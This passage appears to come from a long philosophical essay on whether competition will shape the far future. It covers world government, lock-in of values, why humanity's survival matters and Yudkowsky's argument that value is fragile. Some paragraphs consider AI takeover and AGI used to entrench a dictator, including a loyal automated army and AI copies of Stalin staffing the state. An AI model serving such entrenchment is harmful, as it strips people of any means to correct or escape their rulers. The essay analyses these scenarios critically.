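Governments don't usually tax investment to increase people's enjoyment, and it isn't obvious why they should, since people who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them themselves. Bostrom answers that property rights may fail. More productive agents could rob eudaemonic ones, in a coup or through many small thefts, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour the more productive. Even if existing property were perfectly protected, the unclaimed resources of space would go to whoever reached them first.

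Agents could also lose their values without any theft. If a few eudaemonic agents in each generation come to care only about growth, and fewer change in the other direction, the eudaemonic population will shrink. Bostrom suggests that before altering its mind, an upload could make a safety pact with a copy of its old self, giving the copy the power to reverse the change. This would help only uploads that want to keep their values.

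His remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose that a million people would each pay up to $1,000 to guarantee that such agents exist in the far future, and that $100 from each would be enough. If one contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million, it is worth a tenth of a cent to the person who makes it. So everyone keeps the $100, although everyone would have been better off if all had paid.

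Bostrom doesn't assume that open conflict would wipe out eudaemonic agents. Eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents could join the same side. If mind-scanning let them commit to an alliance permanently, some eudaemonic agents might bargain for a place in the winning one and be safe from then on. But that alliance would be a kind of singleton, and war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create it.

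### Why restraint in one country may not last

Suppose one country uses the tax so that all its uploads save an hour's pay a day. Each can afford a copy every eight days. A neighbour with no such tax has only ten-hour workers, who can afford one every four days. If wages stay the same, after 32 days the first country will have 16 times as many uploads as it started with, and its neighbour will have 256 times as many. The tax stops selection within the first country but not between the two countries.

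Bostrom concludes that countries which protect eudaemonic lives will shrink into insignificance, die out or abandon their policies. They might abandon these policies as soon as they see that they are going to lose. A singleton wouldn't face this pressure, because it would have no outside competitors. To govern distant colonies, it could give every settler a basic desire to obey its laws and to create only descendants who share that desire. It could postpone settling space until it knew how to do this reliably.

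Bostrom's claim is less demanding than it sounds, because he counts so many things as singletons. His examples include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. The claim could still be false if defence were easy, since a country that nobody could conquer wouldn't have to match its neighbours' growth. Bostrom could reply that the neighbours would still get most of the unclaimed stars.

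### Three ways to escape the pressure

Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination among many powers or a strong defensive advantage could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future, and that it is hard to see what else could.

A world government might form voluntarily if international bodies gradually gained the power to enforce their decisions. They now rely mostly on weaker incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds seeking weapons. A new ideology could also unite the world. Assadi points out that an observer in the year 600 who asked which existing empire might rule the Middle East and North Africa would have overlooked the rise of Islam.

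Conquest is the other possibility. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar burst of growth could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That seems too high. If a country that began with 15% outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would reach about 76%. That might still be enough to conquer the rest, depending on the weapons available. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world state that lasted a million years would still cover only a tiny part of the time that life on Earth has left.

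Powers might instead restrain one another without a common ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They monitored one another and needed no outside authority. Countries also agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Agreements about power itself are harder to keep. Suppose two countries both think one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split what they're disputing 60–40 and avoid the losses of a war, but the stronger country might then use its larger share to demand more. Assadi discusses making countries deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or having them jointly build robots to enforce it. Working lie detectors would help leaders prove their intentions.

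But jointly built machines can contain hidden tricks. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament inspection that looked correct to expert readers but could give false results. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying a weapon it still had. Assadi doesn't think anyone can be confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

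Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. They might discover that they had disagreed mostly about facts, or reach similar moral views after enough thought. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. People with different values now agree that health and wealth matter partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of both, they may disagree about what to use them for, and differences that are small now could become very large.

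A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies until none can affect another. Agents might compete hard until they were safe and then live as they liked, as in strategy-stealing. But castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, and strong defences would protect a cruel regime as well as a kind one.

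### How likely is an unchosen future?

Assume that competition will decide the future if all three conditions are missing. An evolutionary future must then be at least as likely as the absence of all three. Assadi writes this as a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

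If these chances are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the bound is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 0.34. If there is also a 10% chance that humanity dies out before any of this matters, the bound falls to 0.336 × 0.9, or about 0.30. All the figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Chances that the three conditions are missing | Lower bound | Lower bound with a 10% chance of earlier extinction |
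|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Assadi concludes that anyone who is very confident that humanity will choose its future must also be very confident that at least one condition will hold. Someone who is only moderately optimistic about each condition can still reach that confidence, as the bottom row shows. But a low bound doesn't mean an evolutionary future is unlikely, because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition.

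The chances also depend on one another. If countries fail to form a world government because they don't trust each other, their treaties will probably fail too, so the figure for coordination should be higher than for treaties in general. Someone who thinks good agents can keep pace without protection could also reject the starting assumption.

### Tyranny without rivals

A world government could stop selection and still be a disaster. Caplan, apparently writing on Econlib (2005), thinks totalitarian states face a dilemma. They need loyal successors to survive, but while freer countries exist, they have to expose potential successors to foreign influences or fall behind. A world government would remove the dilemma, because there would be no other country to fall behind. In a passage Assadi quotes, Caplan adds that a global totalitarian state could stop economic and scientific progress altogether,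 and that this might make it more stable.

People harmed by a world government's policies also couldn't leave, or "vote with their feet", as Somin (2017) argues in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. Emigration saves some of a dictator's subjects and gives governments a reason to treat people better.

It is less clear how much longer a tyranny would last if its ruler never died. Caplan considers succession by far the greatest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Dictators evidently lose power in many other ways. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could also remove some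 of those, for example by giving a ruler a loyal automated army that wouldn't mutiny.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which Stalin copies his mind, or trains an AI system to imitate him closely, and fills the government, police and army with the copies. A later dictator might not need much surveillance, because designers could create citizens who genuinely approved of the regime. Those citizens would like their future, but only because someone had chosen their preferences.

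### Would a world government decay?

Hanson worries that a world government would get worse with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he contrasts open competition, which keeps industries and the living world innovating, with single systems, which tend to decay. Organisms age, large software systems become so tangled that people eventually replace them, and legal codes grow more complex and harder to change. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like open competition or a single decaying system, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

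He poses this as an open question, and his evidence is mixed. Older firms grow more slowly, but firms' death rate doesn't seem to depend on their age. Legal systems can recover when somebody simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. The more worrying difference is that others can replace a firm or an empire that declines, but a world government would have no rivals waiting to replace it.

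Decay would at least make permanent tyranny less likely, since a government that decayed far enough would collapse and competition would resume. The worst case would be a government that performed badly but could still crush any rival. Another post on Overcoming Bias suggests that a harmful world government could preserve itself because it faced no outside threats.

Hanson has since warned, in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, that a well-run world government could be dangerous. He says that governments of the existing kinds probably couldn't run the world for long, but that one using futarchy, his system of betting on which policies will work, might. If its founders gave it the goal of lasting as long as possible and keeping residents content, it could follow that goal exactly and still suppress rivals while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

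*On Evolved Values* considers stopping evolution. It argues that this would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, would risk decay, and would work only until we met expansionist aliens. It judges that the benefits don't justify these drawbacks.

### Could anyone make values last?

Past governments decayed partly because people died, forgot things and disagreed with their predecessors. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. An institution could store whole minds that understood its values in detail, and keep copies in many places so that no local accident could destroy them all.

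Copies also guard against errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting an instruction wrong. If three independent copies vote, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and with five, about 0.001%. Voting works well against random errors, but it fails if a misleading argument persuades every copy. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose reviving an original copy, which has had no chance to drift, and asking what it thinks of a new situation. It would be as if Americans could ask James Madison what he meant by the Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

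They are more confident that information could be preserved than that drift could be prevented. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for a million years, because one that didn't mind stagnating could avoid anything that might change its values. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, setting aside aliens. All of this assumes that people learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do.

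A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Forethought describes leaders who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, then forty, and so on. Ten stages would cover 10,230 years. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten, so it would have to become more secure as it went. If the risk of losing power halved at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its chance of lasting for ever would be about 81%.

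Even if lock-in is feasible, people may not attempt it. Forethought points to the many rulers who have tried to entrench their power or their religion, and expects some people to try again with better tools. Its essay estimates, as a personal judgement, that the variance in the future's possible value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls its earlier case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The argument for feasibility is now much more detailed, but there is still little evidence about how people would use such power.

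If people did use this power to choose values, they could preserve their errors along with their best ideas. Parents who could choose their children's values might remove the disagreements between generations through which some moral progress seems to happen. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics. People, rather than competition, would then have decided the future, but they might have known much less than their descendants could have learned.

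Refusing to make anything permanent is also risky, because someone else could then make something worse permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to build an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could permanently prevent coups, for example, while letting voters change everything else.

### Between open competition and a world state

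A protected niche is a narrower arrangement that might protect eudaemonic agents without controlling everyone else. They could receive a guaranteed tenth of the sunlight in a solar system, while other agents competed for the rest. They wouldn't need to grow as fast as the agents outside, so no tax would have to equalise growth rates. But somebody would have to enforce the boundary against agents that might become far more powerful, and the niche would last only as long as the enforcer did.

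Powers could also limit how they compete, for instance by banning certain weapons or agreeing not to launch probes to settle other stars before a certain date. The CFC agreement is a modest precedent, since countries gave up some profitable chemicals but kept their independence. Forethought suggests that two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, and that both might want this even if the treaty didn't last indefinitely, because it could prevent a war between them. Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote coordination among many powers than to promote a world government.

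Competition would tend to shift to whatever such an agreement left out. If a treaty limited how fast uploads could copy themselves, groups might compete to convert one another's members instead, and the most persuasive values would spread best. The parties would have to keep adding rules. Forethought warns that even a few minimal moral rules could lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

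Assadi also doubts that anyone can achieve much. He measures tractability by how much the best reasonable effort would reduce the chance of value erosion. If competition has usually mattered more than leaders' decisions, deciding to stop it may not accomplish much, though the fishers of Alanya did solve a small problem of the same kind.

One safeguard would be to make every restriction expire unless people voted to renew it, perhaps once a generation. They could then drop rules that had turned out badly without overthrowing anyone. But the vote would be a check only if voters could still disagree with the founders and competition hadn't already changed what the voters wanted.

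## Is continued existence valuable whatever it is that continues?

The value of continued existence probably depends on what continues. Philosophers who defend humanity's survival usually want successors who live well, or who carry on something that people value now. Their arguments give little support to the survival criterion, on which a future succeeds if any line of descendants survives. Bare survival is still useful as a means, because an extinct line can't improve anything later.

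### What is supposed to survive?

People who want "us" to survive may be thinking of the individuals alive today, the human species, or a civilisation with its knowledge and institutions. They may mean a line of descent, in which each generation comes from the one before by birth, copying or design. Or they may want only that some intelligent life exists. These candidates give different verdicts on the same future:

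| Future | Individuals | Species | Civilisation | Line of descent | Intelligent life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few farmers live through a collapse and forget nearly everything | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads replace biological humans and keep their laws and libraries | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious modules, first copied from uploads, run the economy alone | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
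| Humans die out and another animal later evolves intelligence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone alive stops ageing and nobody has children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

The uncertain entries depend on definitions, such as whether an upload counts as the person whose brain was scanned. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life, the broadest candidate for what continues. By that standard, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if another intelligent species evolved on Earth long afterward.

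Whether a line of descent counts as successful also depends on which ancestor one starts from. If humans died out and mice survived, the line that began with the first humans would have ended, but the line that began with the first mammals would be flourishing. Dinosaurs also have living descendants, the birds, but a dinosaur that cared about its own way of life would have had little reason to be pleased that birds survived.

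### Humanity as something worth keeping

Extinction would kill billions of people, but billions will die even if humanity survives. Mogensen suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the main difference is whether other people live on after them, and asks why that should matter.

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) compares two reasons to sustain humanity. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, all else equal, and humanity could still produce a great many. The other is that humanity itself has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value.

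The first answer conflicts with the *intuition of neutrality*, the idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome objects that this sort of neutrality is "greedy", because an addition that is supposed to be neutral can cancel out a real harm. Suppose a policy makes an existing person worse off and also brings a happy new person into existence. The harm alone would make the world worse. But if worlds with different populations are hard to rank, the policy as a whole may count as no worse than doing nothing. If Broome is right, neutrality is harder to defend and counting happy lives looks more attractive. Even so, counting happy lives gives no reason to continue a line whose members are miserable or feel nothing.

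Frick's second answer treats humanity as valuable in something like the way that natural wonders are, which doesn't require counting lives. Someone who values a cathedral will repair it but needn't want a hundred more. In the same way, a small population that lasted might satisfy this reason for preserving humanity just as well as one that filled the galaxy.

Mogensen groups this view with that of G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose you could either add something worth 5 units without destroying anything, or destroy something worth 5 units to add something worth 10. The total rises by 5 either way, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. Cohen would keep the existing thing. Applied to humanity, his attitude counts against letting a fitter line replace us, even if the replacement were somewhat better. The survival criterion allows such a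 replacement, provided the new line descends from the old one.

Frick also doubts that the species is all we mean by "humanity". He imagines generations of humans who don't know that earlier ones existed, so that each starts from scratch. The species survives, he writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Under the survival criterion, this future would be a complete success. He leaves open what humanity's survival requires, so it is hard to say how much change his argument would allow.

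The paper *‘Humanity’* uses this case to show how philosophers can treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, separate from the people who belong to it. Readers may reasonably wonder why such an entity should matter. In *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist view, on which, roughly, an act is wrong only if somebody could reasonably object to it on their own behalf. She considers four possible reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two. On this view, a painless extinction that caused no distress would apparently wrong nobody.

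Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that she and Frick both assume that people who never exist can't be harmed by not existing. Her conclusion is also about wrongness, and something can be a loss without wronging anyone. If lightning destroyed the only copy of a great poem that no living person had read, perhaps nobody would have a complaint, but the loss could still be bad.

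### Why earlier generations need later ones

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts from what people already care about. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that they would be deeply dismayed and that many of their projects would seem less worthwhile.

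Cancer research is his main example. A cure may be decades away, and even an immediate cure would help people only for a short time. It isn't surprising that people give up on a goal they can't reach. But researchers happily work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, so everyone else's deaths would make the work pointless in a way that their own deaths don't.

Grief for friends and family could explain much of this reaction, so Scheffler also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody in the novel has to die early, but humanity will end when the youngest generation dies. James describes widespread apathy, even towards books, food and sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in many of their activities. He points out that everyone now alive will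 soon be dead anyway, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. He concludes that, in this one respect, the existence of strangers in the future matters more to us than our own survival.

Some of the distress might come from disappointed expectations, or from fear of growing old with nobody to provide care. He replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence from the start, and that reliable robot carers wouldn't make the prospect acceptable. He admits that these are guesses about how people would feel. He also makes exceptions for things such as relief from severe pain, and thinks friendship would probably still matter a good deal.

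In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman separates how people would react from how they ought to react, and challenges some of the claims about how they ought to. Scheffler accepts that people in an infertile world could be mistaken to lose confidence. But he thinks they wouldn't see taking a drug that made them falsely believe in future generations as being as good as actually having some, which suggests they care about more than their own peace of mind. The case for stopping work is strong for cancer research and weaker for scholarship. He is unsure whether a historian of the Bulgarian army would have good reason to stop.

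The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's published lectures for Boston Review, objects that something can be necessary for the things we value without mattering more than they do. Nobody could value anything without the Big Bang or oxygen, but we don't care more about oxygen than about our friends. Scheffler had already argued that lacking a mineral in their diet could make someone lose interest in their work, but wouldn't give them a reason to think the work mattered less, whereas humanity's approaching end would. He adds that people care about humanity's future in its own right. These points answer the comparison with oxygen, but they don't establish that strangers matter more than friends. Johnston proposes a fairer test, in which saving the half of humanity you know and love would mean that the species ended a few generations after they died. He says he doesn't know what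 he would choose.

It is also unclear how long humanity would have to last. People don't normally give up their work because the universe will end in billions of years, although a boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* stops doing his homework for that reason. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period after their deaths. Johnston suggests that a few generations might be enough to satisfy each person's self-regarding reasons.

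Suppose that every generation needs at least four later ones to have confidence in its projects. Whether humanity ends after the 100th generation or the 1,000th, the last four will lack that confidence. Delaying the end only changes which generations those are. Each generation would still have a reason to keep humanity going, but these reasons don't obviously add up to a case for the longest possible future.

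Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour ending it sooner, so our descendants may face a conflict between the two kinds of reason. If he is right, longer survival isn't always better even when humans are the ones surviving, let alone whatever might replace them.

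### What kind of successors would be enough?

The projects Scheffler describes need particular kinds of successor. A cure for cancer helps only those who can get cancer. A novelist needs readers, a religious tradition needs people who practise it, and a nation needs people who see themselves as its members. If our successors never got ill, read nothing and had no religion or nation, these projects would be as pointless as if an asteroid had killed everyone.

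In a note, he considers a case in which humans are about to disappear but a new species of person is about to emerge on Earth. He thinks the new species' emergence might be some consolation, depending on what its members were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as our own survival. He thinks most people hope later generations will share their most important values, but also want humans to survive even if those values change in ways they wouldn't welcome.

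So he wants more than shared values, which makes his view more favourable to survival than it may first appear. But he means the survival of human persons, and he doubts that human existence is valuable enough to make every outcome with humans better than every outcome without them.

In lectures at Oxford in 2015, he gave four kinds of reason to care about future generations, which he called reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity. He said these reasons support wanting the chain of generations to continue and its members to live in conditions that help them flourish. The reasons come from a wish to preserve what we already value, including humanity itself, so successors who had kept none of it would satisfy very few of them.

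Johnston draws a similar conclusion in Boston Review. If our present activities matter only because humanity has a future, they presumably require a certain sort of future. He imagines Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, people bred as docile food for aliens, or a humanity that does nothing but appear on reality television. Any of these could be as demoralising as extinction. He isn't sure Scheffler would agree, but finds it hard to see how anyone could stop at the weaker claim that humanity needs some future or other.

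Successors could still differ from us. A commentary published by IEET suggests that they must share at least some of our values, aspirations and needs, and must not live in misery. This standard would allow a great deal of change but rule out much of what the survival criterion accepts.

### Survival as a means

Most good things in the future depend on somebody being alive. People who hope for justice, knowledge or happiness in a thousand years therefore have a reason to prevent extinction, whatever else they disagree about. Extinction is also irreversible, while a surviving society can sometimes correct its mistakes or discover that it had been pursuing the wrong goals.

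This is a good argument for working on survival early, since we need it to achieve the other things we value. It doesn't show that survival would be enough without them.

The value of keeping options open also depends on what the survivors might do. Suppose extinction has a value of zero and some survivors have a 10% chance of eventually building a future worth 1,000. Survival then has an expected value of 100. If they also have a 20% chance of creating a future full of suffering, worth minus 1,000, the expected value falls to minus 100. These figures are invented, but whether survival is better than extinction depends on figures like them, so showing that survival leaves possibilities open isn't enough to show that it is worthwhile. The possibilities must also be ones that somebody could act on. A dictatorship that could never fall might last for a million years and leave its subjects fewer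 choices than they had at the start.

It is easy to start treating survival as an end rather than a means, as an online exchange about whether agents could trust their descendants shows. One commenter wrote that nature "cares" only about survival, and that we should too, assuming our main priority is to avoid eternal obliteration. Another replied that people have many other goals, and that what they choose for breakfast, for example, is rarely the meal that would most help them survive.

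The first commenter answered that much of what people say about their goals is public relations, and that ideas which spread to their hosts' detriment have taken over most human minds. He cited Bostrom as someone who thinks the survival of the species should be a high priority. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers futures in which the species survives, so he evidently wants more than survival. People may misdescribe their motives, but that wouldn't show that their real motive is survival, or that it should be. The commenter's own claim also assumes a priority, which anyone who cares more about something else can reject. What nature favours can't settle the matter, for the reasons Huxley and Moore gave.

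### An economy with nobody in it

Bostrom's society of unconscious modules is a useful test of whether continued existence is valuable whatever continues, because so much survives in it. Suppose the last humans live out comfortable lives in the care of these machines, which then keep the economy growing by themselves.

This is a great success by the survival criterion, at least if copying counts as descent. For the last people, it would be much like James's infertile world with good nursing. The machines could store every novel ever written and produce new ones, but nobody would enjoy them. They could also complete the cancer research, but there would be no patients left to benefit from it.

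The instrumental case gives this economy only a little value. Its machines might one day build conscious minds, and a very small chance of that could be worth having if those minds would live well. But the economy would then be valuable because of the minds it might produce. If we were certain it would never produce any, this reason to value it would disappear, even though the economy would survive just as successfully.

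A defender of the criterion could answer that an intricate, growing system is worth having even if nobody experiences it. Moore, making a similar point about beauty, asked readers to compare a beautiful world that nobody would ever see with one that was just a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. Some people will agree. But the heap of filth exists too, and could last just as long, so Moore's preference depends on beauty. Similarly, anyone who prefers the machine economy to a cloud of dust that lasts equally long must value the economy's complexity or intelligence.

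The test is less decisive for people who doubt we could ever know whether the machines were conscious. They might reasonably prefer a future that could contain minds to one that certainly doesn't, but they would still be assuming that the presence of minds is what matters.

### Survival and survivability

*Survivability* is a disposition to persist, so a civilisation can have it without actually surviving, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A robust civilisation can meet a disaster that nothing could have withstood, and a fragile one can survive by luck.

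Suppose one civilisation has a 10% chance of ending in each century and another has a 1% chance. The fragile one has about a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries, and the robust one has about a 90% chance. If an outside observer initially thought a civilisation equally likely to be either kind, and then saw it last ten centuries, they should put the chance that it was robust at about 72% and the chance that it was fragile but lucky at about 28%. The civilisation's own members can infer even less from its survival, as Bostrom argued about life's past success.

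Survivability also differs from fitness. Another commenter in the online exchange, citing the panda, pointed out that populations often adapt so closely to present conditions that a change wipes them out when a less specialised species would have survived it. Selection can therefore make a population both more numerous and easier to destroy.

To see whether survivability is valuable in itself, imagine two civilisations with the same people and the same events, each lasting exactly 10,000 years. The first could have withstood almost anything, while the second would have collapsed under any serious shock, but no such shock came until the end. Their members lived equally good lives, and it is hard to find anything that makes the first history better.

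The civilisations differ most clearly in what their members were entitled to believe. Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to want confidence in the future, and only the robust civilisation's members could have had good grounds for it. The others were relying on luck, whether or not they knew it. Survivability therefore has some value for people who make long plans, but that value wouldn't exist in a durable system with no conscious members.

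People who admire a friend for recovering from one misfortune after another are probably admiring the friend's courage, good judgement or loyalty rather than resilience itself, since few people admire granite for lasting. A cruel regime with strong defences and loyal successors is also resilient, and its resilience makes its victims worse off.

Nobody can directly ensure that humanity lasts, so anyone who wants it to has to improve its chances of survival. They might store seeds, reduce the risk of war or settle other planets. They would also need to decide what they were protecting. Machines that don't need food or air would be harder to wipe out than people, so a line of descendants could become more durable by replacing its people with such machines.

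## Which traits would our descendants have to keep?

Our descendants would have to keep consciousness and the capacity to live good lives, because without them the future would be good for nobody. They would probably also need some broad ideals, such as love, fairness and curiosity, though perhaps in forms we would find strange. They could drop most of our customs. People who accept the trait criterion disagree mainly about which ideals matter and whether successors with the right traits must also have inherited them from us.

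### How much depends on a single value?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He thinks leaving out even one component of that morality could ruin the rest.

A mind with every human value except boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about pleasant feelings, but not about what they referred to, might feel that it had helped a friend when it hadn't. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them, as Bostrom's unconscious modules would.

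How bad such a loss would be depends on how the components combine. Suppose there are five, each scored from 0 to 1 and all starting at 1. If the value of the future is their sum, losing one removes a fifth of it. If it is their product, losing one removes all of it, and lowering all five to 0.9 removes 41%. Yudkowsky claims that more than one of these losses would be fatal, but not that all of them would be. It is easy to accept that the loss of consciousness would be fatal, but harder to accept this about boredom, because someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would call an endlessly repeated joy a success.

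Some people reply that intelligent agents will always need something like boredom, because they must look for better options as well as use the ones they know. Yudkowsky answers in *In Praise of Boredom* that human boredom is only one way to explore. Suppose an agent will eat 1,000 dinners in a city with 50 restaurants. It could try each restaurant twice, then eat the other 900 dinners at the best one. That might be efficient, but most people would want a change long before the end.

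One critic thinks this argument applies fully only if a single AI system quickly takes over. If many agents keep competing, they may keep developing curiosity and affection for the same reasons humans did. The critic would therefore try to preserve the conditions that produce these traits instead of listing the traits. Millidge's argument about cooperation supports a similar conclusion. But competition would preserve curiosity only to the extent that it gives agents an advantage, so interest in dead languages or distant galaxies might not survive.

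The argument may also prove too much. If small differences in values were enough to make a future worthless, a future run by other humans could be nearly worthless by your standards, since no two people value exactly the same things. Most people don't believe this, probably because small differences do the most damage when one agent pursues its goal as far as physics allows. People with different values usually live side by side, and none of them can remake everything.

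Yudkowsky also considers the objection that he is prejudiced in favour of humans. He answers that he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, and that this is what the future looks like if things go well. But wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a value that some humans hold. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips wouldn't share it, so tolerance of strange minds is one of the traits that would have to survive.

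### Keeping something when a better one is available

Yudkowsky could accept successors who replaced everything we have with something better. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias towards existing valuable things, which would count against even that replacement.

According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, he gives three grounds for this bias. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value it contains. They can value it because of their own relationship to it. And they should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to reshape. Friendship illustrates the first two. You would probably refuse an offer to replace your friends with wittier and kinder ones, even if you didn't think your present friends were the best available.

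Critics can say that love distorts people's preferences, perhaps fortunately, and that Cohen has turned this distortion into a principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, offers a less dismissive explanation of many of the cases, which is that a thing's history can add to its value. Suppose an old manuscript is worth 5 for its beauty and 6 for its history, while a more beautiful new one would be worth 10. Keeping the old manuscript then produces more value, so we don't need a special principle against replacement to justify keeping it.

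In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations and prefers what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which roughly concerns what happens to the valuable objects themselves. Destroying a painting is a loss for that painting, whereas failing to paint another is not a loss for any painting.

Cohen's attitude applies only to existing things that have value, so it gives no reason to preserve slavery or smallpox. A large enough improvement could also justify replacing something valuable. The attitude is a poor guide to traits because it concerns particular things, and all the people it now applies to will be dead long before the far future. Things like a language, a scientific tradition or humanity itself could last that long, but they survive by changing, as a cathedral does when masons replace its stones. Cohen's attitude doesn't tell us how much they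 can change and still count as the same thing.

### Conditions, ideals and customs

The traits people want to preserve fall roughly into three groups.

| Kind of trait | Examples | What a future without it might be like | Could something else replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of any value | Consciousness, welfare | Nobody is there, or everyone is miserable | Probably not |
| Broad ideals | Love, fairness, curiosity | Contented minds care about nobody and learn nothing | Perhaps, by ideals we can't yet imagine |
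| Local customs | Weddings, symphonies, the seven-day week | People live differently | Usually |

Almost everyone who hopes for a good future hopes that somebody will enjoy it. A few people would dispute even the conditions, as G. E. Moore did when he argued that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either.

The ideals are harder to defend because a future can have both consciousness and pleasure without them. For example, billions of conscious minds could each live alone, replaying the same pleasant afternoon for ever. Anyone who finds this disappointing must care about something else as well. Yudkowsky's short list adds variety, contact with something outside one's own feelings, learning, discovery and free choice.

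Hanson sees a difficulty for anyone who wants to preserve "our values", because we can describe those values at many levels of abstraction. At the most concrete level, our descendants would have to keep our taste in clothes, while at the most abstract they would only have to want descendants, which he expects them to want anyway. People who fear losing their values usually mean some level in between, but they rarely say which. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate so much by text that few of them care for music, though they still make art in other forms, and he doesn't think this would be terrible.

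One way to find the right level is to ask why people value something, and to allow any change that serves that reason as well or better. People who lived in caves wanted shelter, and a house provides better shelter. If people value music because it is beautiful and brings them together, an art made of text might replace it. But some people love music for itself, and for them no substitute will be complete.

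These questions don't ultimately lead to reproduction. Parents may love their children because such love helped their ancestors leave descendants, but that explains the origin of the love, not the parents' reason for loving them. A successor that wanted descendants but didn't care about any particular child would have lost parental love, even though it kept the cause of that love.

### Would people in 1500 have approved of us?

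One of Hanson's readers argued that most people in 1500 would have been horrified by our world, in which women vote, gay people live openly and a black man has been president of the United States. We think their horror would have been misplaced. If people are usually appalled by the distant future, our own dismay at what may come could just be parochial.

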